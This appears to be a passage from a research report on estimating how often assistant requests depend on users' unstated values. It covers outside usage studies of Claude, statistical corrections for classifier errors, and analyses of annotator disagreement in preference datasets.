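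Anthropic accepts much of this criticism. Its *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) says that the labs' analyses often answer the labs' own questions, while public datasets lean towards casual use. It also announced that three outside groups had designed their own studies of Claude usage that spring: a lab at Stanford, a lab at Oxford, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each study covered roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026.

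The researchers wrote questions, such as what type of guidance a person was asking for, and Claude answered them for every conversation in the sample. Anthropic's tool, Clio, then grouped the answers, and the researchers saw only the categories and their percentages. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues had introduced Clio to study usage without people reading users' conversations.

The groups were free to publish results that embarrassed Anthropic. By contract, Anthropic could review their work only for user privacy, its own confidential information, material that might help people break its rules, and accuracy. Accuracy could be a broad ground for review, though Anthropic says it otherwise had no say in the findings. It altered or removed some categories that described how users got around its safeguards, and told the researchers which ones and why. Anthropic also paid for the runs and left out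 all Team, Enterprise and API customers, so the pilot has no data on businesses that build Claude into their own software.

The Stanford group has already used the arrangement to find something that Anthropic's own studies hadn't. In more than half of conversations, people delegated consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly kept such work for themselves. Many of these tasks probably involve choices about values, but the group didn't measure that.

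An outside group could use the same arrangement to ask, for each conversation, whether a user with different values would have needed a different answer. The question would be hard to word. Claude's answers are sensitive to small changes in wording, as Anthropic points out, and errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the conversations. Anthropic's own staff deal with this by revising their questions over several weeks. The outside groups had to test theirs on WildChat instead, where they could check the answers against the text, and some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic. A question about values would be especially vulnerable to this. Its wording might be refined to separate taste from values in WildChat's many stories, then applied to thousands of conversations about software and contracts, where the usual confusion is between values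 and missing facts.

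## How far can classifier errors move an estimate?

Most of the prevalence figures so far come from language models that labelled requests, and these models make mistakes. How much the mistakes matter depends mainly on how common the category is. A 2 per cent error rate barely changes an estimate of 44 per cent, but a 1 per cent error rate could account for all of an estimate of 0.92 per cent.

### Two error rates and a correction

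A classifier can miss requests that belong to a category, and it can flag requests that don't. Its sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of members that it flags. Its specificity is the share of non-members that it doesn't flag, so a classifier with a specificity of 0.95 flags 5 in every 100 non-members.

Let *θ* be the true share of requests in the category, *p* the share that the classifier flags, *Se* its sensitivity and *Sp* its specificity. The flagged requests consist of true members that it found and non-members that it flagged by mistake:

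*p* = *Se* × *θ* + (1 − *Sp*)(1 − *θ*).

Solving for *θ* gives the standard correction:

*θ* = (*p* + *Sp* − 1) / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1).

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for language models that stand in for human judges. The denominator is the rate at which the classifier flags members minus the rate at which it flags non-members. If it is zero, the classifier's output contains no information about the category, so no formula can correct the estimate.

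### A common category and a rare one

Anthropic's reviewers found that the filter behind the 44 per cent figure put 97.8 per cent of conversations on the right side of the line. That is an overall accuracy, so using it for both sensitivity and specificity is an assumption for illustration. It gives

(0.44 + 0.978 − 1) / (0.978 + 0.978 − 1) ≈ 43.7 per cent.

The published margin of error around 97.8 per cent extends down to 94.2 per cent. Setting both rates to 94.2 per cent gives an estimate of 43.2 per cent, less than a percentage point from the original estimate. The change is small because false alarms and misses nearly cancel when about half of the conversations belong to the category.

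Classifier errors cancel less well if they are all of one kind. The reviewers found two mistakes in 90 conversations. Suppose 45 of the 90 were subjective. The corrected share would be 41.4 per cent if both mistakes were false alarms and 46.0 per cent if both were misses. The small number of checked conversations adds a similar amount of uncertainty. With the same even split and both rates at 0.978, Lee and colleagues' variance formula gives a margin of roughly 3 points either way, compared with a tenth of a point from sampling the log. Neither problem changes the finding that a large minority of conversations pass the filter.

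Even a much weaker classifier can give a reasonable total for a common category. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), a study of security flaws in add-ons for AI agents, reports a sensitivity of 82.5 per cent and a specificity of 94.2 per cent for its classifier. Correcting for the classifier's errors moved the study's estimate only from 26.1 to 26.5 per cent.

Classifier errors can distort estimates of rare categories much more than those of common ones. GPT-4o-mini classified 92 of 10,000 WildChat messages as requests for advice, and Poole and Jahanbakhsh report no human check of that step. Suppose, again only for illustration, that its sensitivity was 0.90 and its specificity 0.995. The corrected share would then be 0.47 per cent, about half of the published 0.92 per cent, because about 50 of the 92 messages would be false positives.

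| | Flagged as advice | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Really advice | 42 | 5 | 47 |
| Not advice | 50 | 9,903 | 9,953 |
| Total | 92 | 9,908 | 10,000 |

The classifier wrongly flags only one in 200 of the messages that don't belong in the category, but there are so many of these messages that false alarms outnumber the real cases.

If specificity falls to 0.99, the formula gives −0.09 per cent, which is impossible. A classifier with that specificity would flag about 100 messages in a sample of 10,000 that contained no requests for advice, and GPT-4o-mini flagged only 92. Researchers usually report such a result as zero, as *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does in a study of scientific peer review. A better conclusion here is that GPT-4o-mini's specificity must have been about 99 per cent or higher. The estimate still varies widely within that range. With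 sensitivity at 0.90, the true share is 0.02 per cent if specificity is 0.991 and 0.91 per cent if it is 0.999.

Missed cases could also make the published figure too low. If GPT-4o-mini raised no false alarms but found only 30 per cent of the requests for advice, the true share would be 3.1 per cent. Jiang and colleagues labelled the same share of their own WildChat sample as personal advice, so missed cases alone could explain the gap between the two studies.

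Companies that look for rare violations of their rules have the same problem. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system that Pinterest runs every day. Their rule of thumb is to apply the correction once the false alarm rate reaches about a tenth of the measured share. For an estimate of 0.92 per cent, that means correcting whenever specificity is below about 99.9 per cent.

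Applying the correction takes a lot of human labelling, because researchers have to measure specificity very precisely. Under the assumptions in the table, people would have to check about 5,900 messages that are not requests for advice to reduce the margin of error to 0.2 points. Without the classifier, people would only have to label a random sample of about 4,500 messages. Lee and colleagues find that a corrected classifier has its greatest advantage over human labels alone when the true share is near one half.

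### Prediction-powered inference

Researchers can also measure the classifier's net error directly and subtract it. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed this approach for many kinds of estimate. For a simple share, it has four steps:

1. Run the classifier on a large set of requests and record the share it flags.
2. Draw a random sample from the same population, have people label it, and run the classifier on it too.
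3. Within the sample, subtract the share that people put in the category from the share that the classifier flagged.
4. Subtract that difference from the share in the large set.

Suppose a classifier flags 10 per cent of 100,000 requests. In a separate random sample of 1,000, it flags 100, but people put only 80 in the category. They agree with 70 of the flags, reject 30 and add 10 requests that the classifier missed. In this sample, the classifier overestimates the share by 2 percentage points, so the corrected estimate for the 100,000 requests is 8 per cent.

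If *n* requests have human labels and *N* do not, the 95 per cent margin of error is

1.96 × √(*σ*²ₑ / *n* + *σ*²_f / *N*),

where *σ*²ₑ is the variance of the classifier's error on a request (1 for a false alarm, −1 for a miss, 0 otherwise) and *σ*²_f is the variance of its flags. In the example, the margin is 1.2 points. The 1,000 human labels alone would give the same estimate with a margin of 1.7 points, and people would have to label about 1,800 requests to match the combined method. The method saves labels because the classifier and the people disagree about only 40 of the 1,000 requests, so the error varies less than the labels do.

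A poor classifier can make the margin of error wider than it would be without one. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this by weighting the classifier's output according to how well it predicts the human labels. As the weight approaches zero, the estimate approaches the one from human labels alone.

### What happens when researchers count values

In *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers*, Yeste and Rosso (2026) tested these methods on a task close to this report's. Experts had labeled 14,569 sentences from news articles and party manifestos with the 19 values in Schwartz's theory, and Yeste and Rosso checked whether a classifier could reproduce the experts' totals.

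The size and direction of the error depended on the classifier's threshold, which published studies may not report. The classifier gives each sentence a probability for each value and counts the value as present if that probability is above the threshold. At the usual threshold of 0.5, it found 39 per cent fewer mentions of values than the experts did. When Yeste and Rosso instead chose the threshold that maximised F1, a standard score that balances misses against false alarms, it found 28 per cent more than the experts. F1 gives no credit for correctly leaving a sentence unlabelled, so for rare values it favours applying labels liberally.

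The classifier overcounted by 28 per cent, but its total came within 1 per cent when the thresholds were set so that it labelled each value as often as the experts had in a separate sample. The F1 score was practically the same in both cases, so a good benchmark score is weak evidence that a classifier counts correctly.

The language models in the log studies don't use an explicit threshold, but the wording of their instructions has much the same effect. Yeste and Rosso also tried Gemma-2-9B, a small language model, with labelled examples in its prompt, and it overcounted values by 61 to 86 per cent, depending on the set-up. Those figures are a poor guide to the error rates of current models, which are far more capable. Researchers would still need to check the newer models' counts against human labels.

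An accurate total didn't guarantee accurate comparisons between groups. Yeste and Rosso compared sentences from nine source languages and found 126 statistically significant differences between pairs of languages in the expert labels.

| Method | Average error in a difference | Significant differences found |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier counts with matched thresholds | 1.29 points | 49% |
| The same counts after the standard correction | 3.02 points | 37% |
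| Expert labels from a separate sample alone | 1.34 points | 74% |
| Prediction-powered inference | 0.94 points | 86% |

The standard correction made the estimates worse because it assumes the same error rates in every group. Yeste and Rosso show this most clearly by comparing manifestos with news. For one value, concern for everyone's welfare, the classifier wrongly flagged 8.1 per cent of manifesto sentences and 2.8 per cent of news sentences. Corrections that used one set of error rates for both exaggerated the differences between them by a factor of 2.6 to 3.9.

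Prediction-powered inference did better because it used expert labels for about 58 documents in each language. With about 22 per language, it still found more of the significant differences than simple counts did, but with about six it did worse. Anyone who wants to compare value questions across countries or products should therefore have people label requests from each one, rather than check the classifier once and apply the result everywhere.

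### Error rates on unfamiliar data

A classifier can perform very differently on requests unlike those it learned from. In *Bias Ahead*, Voria, De Lucia and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to recognise sensitive prompts, whose subject makes a biased or harmful reply more likely. They used SQuARe, a dataset of questions based on South Korean news headlines, and their own dataset, SENSY, which combines prompts from Chatbot Arena with others that ChatGPT generated.

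The classifier trained on SQuARe was 96 per cent accurate on other SQuARe questions. On SENSY, where 21 per cent of prompts are sensitive, it found 98.5 per cent of the sensitive prompts, but only 22.1 per cent of the prompts it flagged were sensitive. That is hardly better than flagging everything. A researcher who used the share of flagged prompts to estimate prevalence would have reported about 94 per cent instead of 21 per cent.

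This classifier was already poor on its own data, where its accuracy was high because almost all the examples were sensitive and it labelled almost all of them that way. The classifier trained on SENSY is a fairer test. For that classifier, the denominator of the correction (sensitivity plus specificity minus one) was about 0.60 on SENSY and 0.26 on SQuARe, where it missed nearly half of the sensitive questions.

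The correction also becomes unstable as that denominator shrinks. For the SQuARe classifier on SENSY it was about 0.05, so an error of one point in the observed share would move the corrected share by about 19 points. Fiedler (2026) found in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that a model judge's error rates can change even when it marks a different model's answers. When Mistral Large marked biology answers, the denominator was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for another's. In Fiedler's simulations, correcting a comparison with error rates measured on the wrong model's answers sometimes made it worse than leaving it uncorrected.

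The 14 per cent recall that Herlihy and colleagues measured on artificial requests probably doesn't carry over to real queries either. GPT-4 flagged more than 23 per cent of the real queries, so if recall were 14 per cent there, it would have flagged complete requests more often than incomplete ones.

### Errors that no correction repairs

These methods bring a classifier's count closer to what human labellers would have counted, but they don't fix the estimate if the labellers were counting something other than requests that depend on unstated values. For example, after the 44 per cent figure is corrected to 43.7 per cent, it still includes the questions about software design, which Huang and colleagues deliberately counted as subjective.

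The corrections also treat the human labels as the truth. Lee and colleagues assume that people agree or have a rule for settling disagreements. *AraCrypto-ML* (2026), a study of Arabic Facebook posts about cryptocurrency, shows how much an estimate can depend on whose labels are used. The classifier labelled 23.3 per cent of posts as educational. Correcting against the study's agreed labels gave 19.5 per cent, while using one annotator's labels gave 12.7 per cent and using the other's gave 24.0 per cent. More data would narrow the margin around each figure but would not show which annotator was right.

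This is a serious problem for value-underdetermined requests, because labellers have to imagine users with priorities different from their own. Someone who thinks every sensible person would choose the secure job may label a career question as having one right answer.

### A sample that could support an estimate

To estimate what share of requests to one assistant in one month are value-underdetermined, researchers should have people label that property directly, rather than a stand-in such as "subjective" or "open-ended". The instructions should settle recurring borderline cases, such as supplement safety and software design. Labellers also need to see the earlier part of the conversation, since the user may already have said what matters to them.

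The researchers would then draw requests at random from the whole month's traffic. To estimate a share of requests, they should not limit the sample to one per user. But requests from the same person tend to be alike, so they should calculate the margin of error by repeatedly resampling users rather than individual requests.

For a simple random sample, the number of requests that people must label is approximately

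*n* = 1.96² × *θ*(1 − *θ*) / *h*²,

where *θ* is the expected share and *h* is the margin of error at 95 per cent confidence. Several requests per user would raise these numbers.

| Expected share | Margin of error | Requests to label |
|---|---|---|
| 44% | ±3 points | 1,052 |
| 20% | ±2 points | 1,537 |
| 6% | ±1 point | 2,167 |
| 1% | ±0.2 points | 9,508 |
| 0.25% | ±0.05 points | 38,320 |

About 1,500 requests would therefore be enough for a useful first estimate if the true share is anywhere near 20 per cent. Having three people label each request would still be affordable, and it is worth doing because Dobi and colleagues found that the majority decision of three reviewers matched experts' decisions noticeably better than a single reviewer's did.

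For a rare category, such as advice with a value conflict, a classifier can make the work much cheaper by choosing which requests people label. Suppose it flags 2 per cent of traffic. The researchers have people label 1,000 flagged requests and 3,000 unflagged ones, and find that 500 of the flagged and 6 of the unflagged belong to the category. Weighting each group by its share of traffic gives

0.02 × (500 / 1,000) + 0.98 × (6 / 3,000) ≈ 1.2 per cent,

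with a margin of about 0.17 points. A simple random sample would need about 16,000 requests to do as well. The classifier's mistakes don't bias this estimate, because every label comes from a person, though a worse classifier would widen the margin.

Labelling only the flagged requests to save money would be a mistake, because the six cases among the unflagged ones represent about a sixth of the total and account for most of the remaining uncertainty. Pinterest uses a more refined version of this design, in which items with higher risk scores are more likely to be sampled but every item has some chance. In three policy areas, this raised the share of sampled items that broke the rules by a factor of 6 to 11.

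The main obstacle to measuring a classifier's errors is privacy, since people would have to read the requests. Researchers could ask a random sample of users for permission, but those who agree may have less private things to discuss. Even then, a company could use their requests to measure the classifier's sensitivity and specificity, run it on all traffic, and apply the standard correction. The correction works even if users who agree ask value questions at a different rate from other users, but it assumes that the classifier's sensitivity and specificity are the same for both groups. That assumption would be hard to check for the requests people are least willing to share, such as those about a marriage or a debt, where the user's values may matter most.

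## How often do annotators disagree, and over what?

Annotators who compare two responses bring their own priorities, so a split vote may mean that their priorities differ. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found split votes on 39 per cent of the response pairs in one dataset and 24 per cent in another. Most of the splits were about the style of the responses or the meaning of the request, and only a small share were clearly about values.

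### Two datasets with the individual votes

Developers who publish preference data usually combine annotators' votes on each pair of responses into one label, which hides any disagreement. Zhang and colleagues obtained the individual votes for two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2.

| | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Response pairs | About 10,000 | About 12,000 |
| Annotators per pair | Four | Three to five |
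| Task | Say which response is better, and whether significantly or slightly, or call a tie | Score each response from 1 to 5 for helpfulness |
| Pairs with diverging preferences | 39% | 24% |
| Agreement (weighted kappa) | 0.268 | 0.389 |

A pair of responses has diverging preferences if annotators disagreed about which was better and at least one of them had a significant preference. For example, a pair counts if three people slightly prefer the first response and a fourth thinks the second is significantly better. HelpSteer2's annotators scored each response instead of comparing the two directly, so Zhang and colleagues subtracted one score from the other and treated a gap of one point as a slight preference and a larger gap as a significant one.

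A stricter rule would count only pairs where each response had at least one annotator who thought it significantly better. Of 500 MultiPref pairs that the researchers set aside for testing, 178 had diverging preferences, but only 74 (15 per cent) met the stricter rule. The corresponding figures for HelpSteer2 were 147 and 69 (12 per cent) out of 576 pairs.

The kappa coefficient compares the disagreement in the data with what chance would produce. In the weighted version used here,

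*κ* = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ,

where *D*ₒ is the average squared distance between two annotators' answers on the same pair, and *D*ₑ is the average if someone had matched the answers at random. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance gives 0. MultiPref's 0.268 means that judging the same pair brought people's answers only about 27 per cent closer together than random matching would. That is low for data that developers use to teach an assistant what people want.

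Filtering raised agreement on helpfulness in the HelpSteer2 dataset from 0.465 to 0.791. In *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) kept the three annotations that agreed best for each sample, dropped about 10 per cent of samples because the scores still differed too much, and excluded roughly half of all annotations. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) gives a kappa of 0.878 for HelpSteer2-Preference, a related dataset with direct comparisons. Some of the discarded work was careless, and removing it made sense, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that annotators can also differ because the task is subjective. Anyone who measured disagreement on the cleaned data would miss the disagreement that came from subjectivity as well as from carelessness.

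The rate also depends on what counts as a disagreement. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) re-analysed MultiPref, where two crowdworkers and two experts with relevant training annotated each pair. The two experts disagreed 50.1 per cent of the time, compared with 39 per cent for all four annotators. The rate is presumably higher because Jha counts it as a disagreement when one expert chooses a tie and the other a preference, and doesn't discard slight preferences.

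### Ten causes

Zhang and colleagues read 100 randomly chosen cases of diverging preferences from each dataset and identified ten causes of disagreement, which they sorted into four groups. A case can have more than one cause.

| Group | Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task underspecification | Task underspecification | Asked to act as a database server, one response describes itself and the other shows a command prompt | 20% | 22% |
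| Response style | Verbosity | Advice on a gold or silver necklace, in 356 words or 53 | 38% | 44% |
| Response style | Format | Two kinds of hot pot, compared in a list or under headings | 20% | 32% |
| Response style | Aesthetic taste | Two bean recipes in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | Complexity | Schrödinger's cat, explained at two technical levels | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | Asked about physically disciplining a pet, one response rejects the idea and the other lists methods | 16% | 0% |
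| Refusals | Capabilities | Given a garbled sum, one response gives up and the other guesses what it means | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Comply or refuse | Ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Refuse or refuse | Two ways of rejecting the premise of a question about Latinos | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Errors | Two unsuitable algorithms for a problem in number theory | 14% | 24% |

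The refusal labels are designed to overlap. "Safety" and "capabilities" describe why an assistant might decline, while the other two describe which kinds of response the annotators were comparing, so a single case could have one label of each type.

The percentages add up to 161 for MultiPref and 162 for HelpSteer2 because each case has about 1.6 causes on average. Style accounts for half of the labels in MultiPref and two thirds in HelpSteer2, and style and underspecification together account for 63 and 80 per cent. The paper's main point is that errors are a fairly small part of both. Most of these dissents seem to reflect what people wanted from a response, though developers commonly treat a dissenting vote as noise.

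The labels are only moderately reliable. Three researchers who had helped devise the scheme independently labelled the causes of split votes in 50 further cases from each dataset. When only identical sets of causes counted as agreement, kappa was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. Krippendorff's alpha, which gives partial credit for overlapping sets, was 0.68 and 0.62.

The researchers were also inferring annotators' reasons from the text of two responses. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) analyses reasons that annotators wrote themselves, and only 5.9 per cent of these mentioned stylistic factors. That figure excludes verbosity and complexity, which the study treats separately, and annotators may have left out stylistic reasons because they were told to concentrate on substance. Still, someone who preferred the shorter necklace advice might have said it was more helpful, while a researcher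 comparing its 53 words with the other response's 356 would naturally attribute the preference to length.

### How much of this is about values?

None of the ten causes is called "values". Safety is the nearest, since people who disagree about whether an assistant should explain how to hit a dog probably disagree about how to treat animals, or about how far an assistant should go along with a user. It appears in 16 per cent of MultiPref's diverging cases, and

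0.16 × 0.39 ≈ 0.06,

so roughly 6 per cent of all MultiPref pairs have a disagreement that involves safety.

This figure is a rough estimate. Zhang and colleagues don't state whether the percentages come from the 100 cases they used to build the scheme or the 50 they labelled afterwards. With 100 cases, the 95 per cent interval around 16 per cent runs from about 10 to 24 per cent, which puts the share of all pairs between 4 and 10 per cent. With 50 cases, the interval would be wider. Annotators may have split mainly over length or format in some of the safety cases, because a disagreement can have more than one cause. The other refusal labels might also involve values. If every case labelled "comply or refuse" or "refuse or refuse" involved values, and none of these overlapped with the safety cases, the share would rise to 16 per cent of all pairs.

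The choice of prompts matters even more, as HelpSteer2's zero for safety suggests. According to *Feedback Forensics* (2025), MultiPref includes prompts from Anthropic's Harmless dataset, in which people tried to draw harmful replies from an assistant. More than 95 per cent of HelpSteer2's prompts come from ShareGPT, a site where people posted their ChatGPT conversations, and its annotators had instructions to flag unsafe content. A developer could raise or lower the 6 per cent by changing how many provocative prompts the dataset includes.

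Disagreement about safety doesn't always come from differing values, either. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) examined language models that labelled items from BeaverTails, a safety dataset. Each pair of models gave conflicting labels to 10 to 20 per cent of items, even when both came from the same family. The study then modelled how individual annotators, both human and AI, decide what is unsafe. It attributed some differences between annotators to different readings of the same instructions, and others to different priorities among demographic groups. Clearer instructions would remove only the first kind of difference.

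Annotator disagreements also match value-underdetermined requests poorly for a more basic reason. Annotators who argue over the video game disagree about what an assistant should do for anyone who asks, while the person who asked presumably wants the ideas. Hardly anyone thinks an assistant should refuse a career question, but the best answer depends on the asker's priorities. The safety label would not cover a split over a career question. Annotators' disagreement there would probably be classed as task underspecification if one response assumed that the user cared most about security and the other assumed fulfilment, or as verbosity if one was also much longer.

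Subject matter is another rough clue to what annotators disagree over. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of long research reports. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.503 for law and regulation and 0.476 for science and technology, but 0.371 for daily life and 0.348 for the arts. Differences in values or in taste would both produce this pattern, and the low figure for the arts suggests that taste explains a good part of it.

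### More annotators find more disagreement

Suppose that a share *p* of all possible annotators prefers response A and the rest prefer B, with no ties. If *k* of them vote independently, the chance that all choose A is *p*ᵏ, and the chance that all choose B is (1 − *p*)ᵏ. In every other case at least one person dissents, so the chance of a dissent is

1 − *p*ᵏ − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

| Annotators | 99% prefer one response | 90% prefer one response | 50% prefer each |
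|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 18% | 50% |
| 3 | 3% | 27% | 75% |
| 4 | 4% | 34% | 88% |
| 5 | 5% | 41% | 94% |
| 25 | 22% | 93% | Almost 100% |

The people in each column don't change from row to row. When people split nine to one, a study with three annotators would usually record a consensus, and a study with 25 would almost always record a disagreement. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) notes the same tendency in practice and warns that lower agreement among more annotators doesn't indicate worse work.

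The number of annotators affects the comparison between HelpSteer2 and MultiPref. HelpSteer2 started with three annotators per sample and added two more only when the first three differed by more than two points on helpfulness, for an average of 3.41. The extra annotators mostly joined where people already disagreed, so the dataset behaves much as if it had three annotators per sample. Adding a fourth person would raise a three-person disagreement rate of 24 per cent to 31 per cent if annotators favoured one response by the same lopsided majority in every pair, or to 28 per cent if they split evenly on some pairs and agreed on the rest. The additional annotator could therefore account for between a quarter and a half of the gap between the two datasets. These estimates are approximate because the formula ignores ties and the special treatment of slight preferences.

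By the same arithmetic, very different patterns of opinion can produce the same rate. MultiPref's 39 per cent could arise if, on every pair, about 88 per cent of people preferred the same response, or if opinion were evenly divided on 45 per cent of pairs and unanimous on the rest. With 25 annotators per pair, the two would be easy to tell apart, since about 95 per cent of pairs would have a dissenter in the first case and still only 45 per cent in the second.

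For part of Infinity-Chat, Jiang and colleagues recruited 25 people to judge each of 500 pairs of responses to 50 open-ended queries. Votes on some pairs were spread almost evenly over the available answers, while other pairs had a clear favourite. Researchers can use this kind of data to estimate how large the minority is on each pair, rather than only detect whether there is one.

The average disagreement between two annotators is better for comparing datasets than the share of response pairs with any dissent, because its expected value doesn't depend on how many people voted. That value is 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability that an annotator prefers the first response. In the research-report study, for example, two experts disagreed 28.6 per cent of the time on average, but in the same votes the three experts were not unanimous on 42.2 per cent of pairs.

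### The responses decide what people can disagree about

How often annotators disagree about a request depends on the two responses they see, because they can only disagree about differences between those responses. Even with a factual question like "What's the capital of France?", annotators may well split over length if one reply is a single word and the other adds three paragraphs of history. They may be unanimous on a career question, whatever they think about security and fulfilment, if both replies list the same considerations and one contains a glaring mistake.

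Whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift depends on the recipient's taste, which the user left out. But neither response recommends a metal. Both say the choice depends on personal preference, one in a brief remark and the other at the end of a list of factors. The annotators could therefore disagree only about how much a response should say.

MultiPref's 10,461 pairs use only 5,323 prompts, according to *ResponseRank* (2025), an average of about two pairs per prompt. The same prompt can therefore have both a divisive pair of responses and a unanimous one. The 39 per cent is a share of pairs, and the share of prompts with at least one divisive pair could be higher or lower. The quality gap between the models doesn't seem to explain which pairs are divisive. Jha found that expert and crowd majorities differed on 48 per cent of pairs from closely matched models and 51 per cent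 from widely separated ones.

Disagreements over values may be especially easy to miss, because the responses annotators compare often express similar values. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and generated responses to the same everyday prompts with 21 language models. They looked at two dimensions from international surveys of values, one contrasting religion and tradition with secular reasoning and the other contrasting economic and physical security with individual self-expression. People in every country varied widely on both. But when a model produced four responses to a prompt in the usual way, on average only 15 per cent of the sets included one that leaned towards tradition, and 30 per cent included one that leaned towards security.

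The paper's example is a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If both candidate replies are secular, a religious annotator and an atheist can both prefer the better-written one, and the dataset records a consensus. When the researchers asked a model for four responses representing diverse values, without specifying which values, the shares rose to 60 per cent for tradition and 53 per cent for security. The same annotators would probably disagree more over these responses to the same prompts.

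Disagreement also depends on what annotators are asked. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 20 people in Malaysia prompts about locally contested issues and let them accept as many of three responses as they liked. Three people judged each prompt. On 85 of 107 prompts (79 per cent), a majority accepted more than one response. If the researchers had asked for a single favourite, some of those people would have chosen different responses even though all of them found those responses acceptable.

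Chua and colleagues take this as a sign that several legitimate viewpoints coexist, and some of the participants' written reasons support that reading. The 79 per cent is weaker evidence, because it could arise simply from participants being willing to accept most responses. They accepted 65 per cent of all the responses they saw, and if each judgement had been an independent draw with that chance of acceptance, about 80 per cent of prompts would have had two or more responses with majority support.

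Annotators can split even when they have no lasting disagreement, because the same person may rate the same reply differently at different times. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* reports that one annotator scored a neutral reply about whether Kanye is a good role model 87 on one occasion and 54 on another.

We can't multiply a disagreement rate by a fixed factor to get the share of value-underdetermined requests. The rate can be too high because people also disagree over length, or too low because every response on offer assumes the same priorities. The prompts are also not a random sample of what users ask. HelpSteer2 removed prompts that contained code or were not in English, sorted the rest into about 1,000 topics, sampled the topics evenly and gave extra weight to the most complex prompts. This is sensible for training a reward model on varied material, but it counts a rare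 topic as much as a common one and excludes the programming requests that make up a large part of Claude's traffic.

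## How can disagreement over values be told apart from error, taste and indifference?

Annotators may disagree because they hold different values, like different writing styles or misread a reply. Some may have no real preference and pick something to finish the task. Researchers need more information than the votes to tell these causes apart.

### Noise or signal

Researchers who treat disagreement as noise assume that each item has a correct label, which annotators sometimes miss. Taking the majority answer then reduces errors. If three annotators each have an independent 80 per cent chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, the majority is right 90 per cent of the time, rising to 94 per cent with five annotators. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, give the example of counting how often the name "Susan" appears in a document. Only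 one count is correct, so anyone who gets a different one has made a mistake, and outvoting them loses nothing.

The best argument for treating disagreement as signal is that some tasks have no correct label. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022), which proposed that term for disagreement with legitimate causes, argues that researchers who discard it lose useful information. Forcing annotators to agree can also make the labels worse. Kraus and Kroll recount how researchers studying television violence pursued agreement so single-mindedly that their annotators agreed on labels that put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, a grouping few viewers would have accepted.

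Some disagreement also depends predictably on who is judging, which wouldn't be true of random mistakes. In *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of more than 110 works on annotator disagreement, Xu and Jurgens (2026) cite evidence that people's moral values affect what they find offensive more than their geographic or cultural background does.

Kraus and Kroll think the meaning of disagreement depends on the task. Disagreement over a count of names is noise, but disagreement over whether language is sexist is informative, because people have to draw on their own beliefs and experience to decide. They add that people also make mistakes on subjective tasks. This makes comparisons of assistants' responses hard to interpret, because a single pair can involve both mistakes and differences in values. Suppose one reply to a career question favours fulfilment but gets a pension calculation wrong. An annotator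 who missed the mistake and another who cares most about fulfilment could both vote for it.

Adding more annotators is not enough to tell error apart from disagreement over values. If 30 per cent of people misread an item, about 30 out of 100 annotators will dissent, just as they would if 30 per cent held different values.

### Data, task and annotator

Xu and Jurgens group the sources of disagreement into the data, the task and the annotators. All three could cause disagreement over replies to the question "Is coffee good for you?" The data are incomplete because the question doesn't mention the user's blood pressure. The task may be unclear if the instructions ask for the "more helpful" reply without defining helpfulness. The annotators may differ in their values or knowledge, or one of them may be tired. These sources interact, since the same text can be clear under one set of instructions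 and ambiguous under another.

The survey also separates systematic variation, which has a pattern that a model could learn, from random variation, which has none. An annotator who always favours cautious advice varies systematically, while one who occasionally clicks the wrong button varies randomly. Systematic variation isn't always about values, though, because an annotator who never reads past the first paragraph also makes predictable choices.

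### Answers without a preference behind them

Some annotators may have no preference to report. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on the political scientist Philip Converse's 1964 finding that many people's answers to the same political questions changed almost at random between surveys. Such answers are called non-attitudes, and people give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

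Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish four kinds of response and suggest ways to detect each. The last column shows how they classified 44 cases, described below, in which someone gave the same exchange different scores on different occasions.

| Kind of response | What it is | How to detect it | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | An answer from someone with no real view | Ask again later and look for large swings on content that gives no reason for them | 25 (57%) |
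| Constructed preference | A view formed on the spot from whatever stands out | Reword the item without changing its meaning | 14 (32%) |
| Measurement artifact | A result of confusion, inattention or a badly designed task | Change the order of the responses, look for illogical scores, and check how different groups interpret the criteria | 4 (9%) |
| Genuine preference | A real attitude, though perhaps not a fully settled one | Check that it holds across time and wording and fits the person's other views | 1 (2%) |

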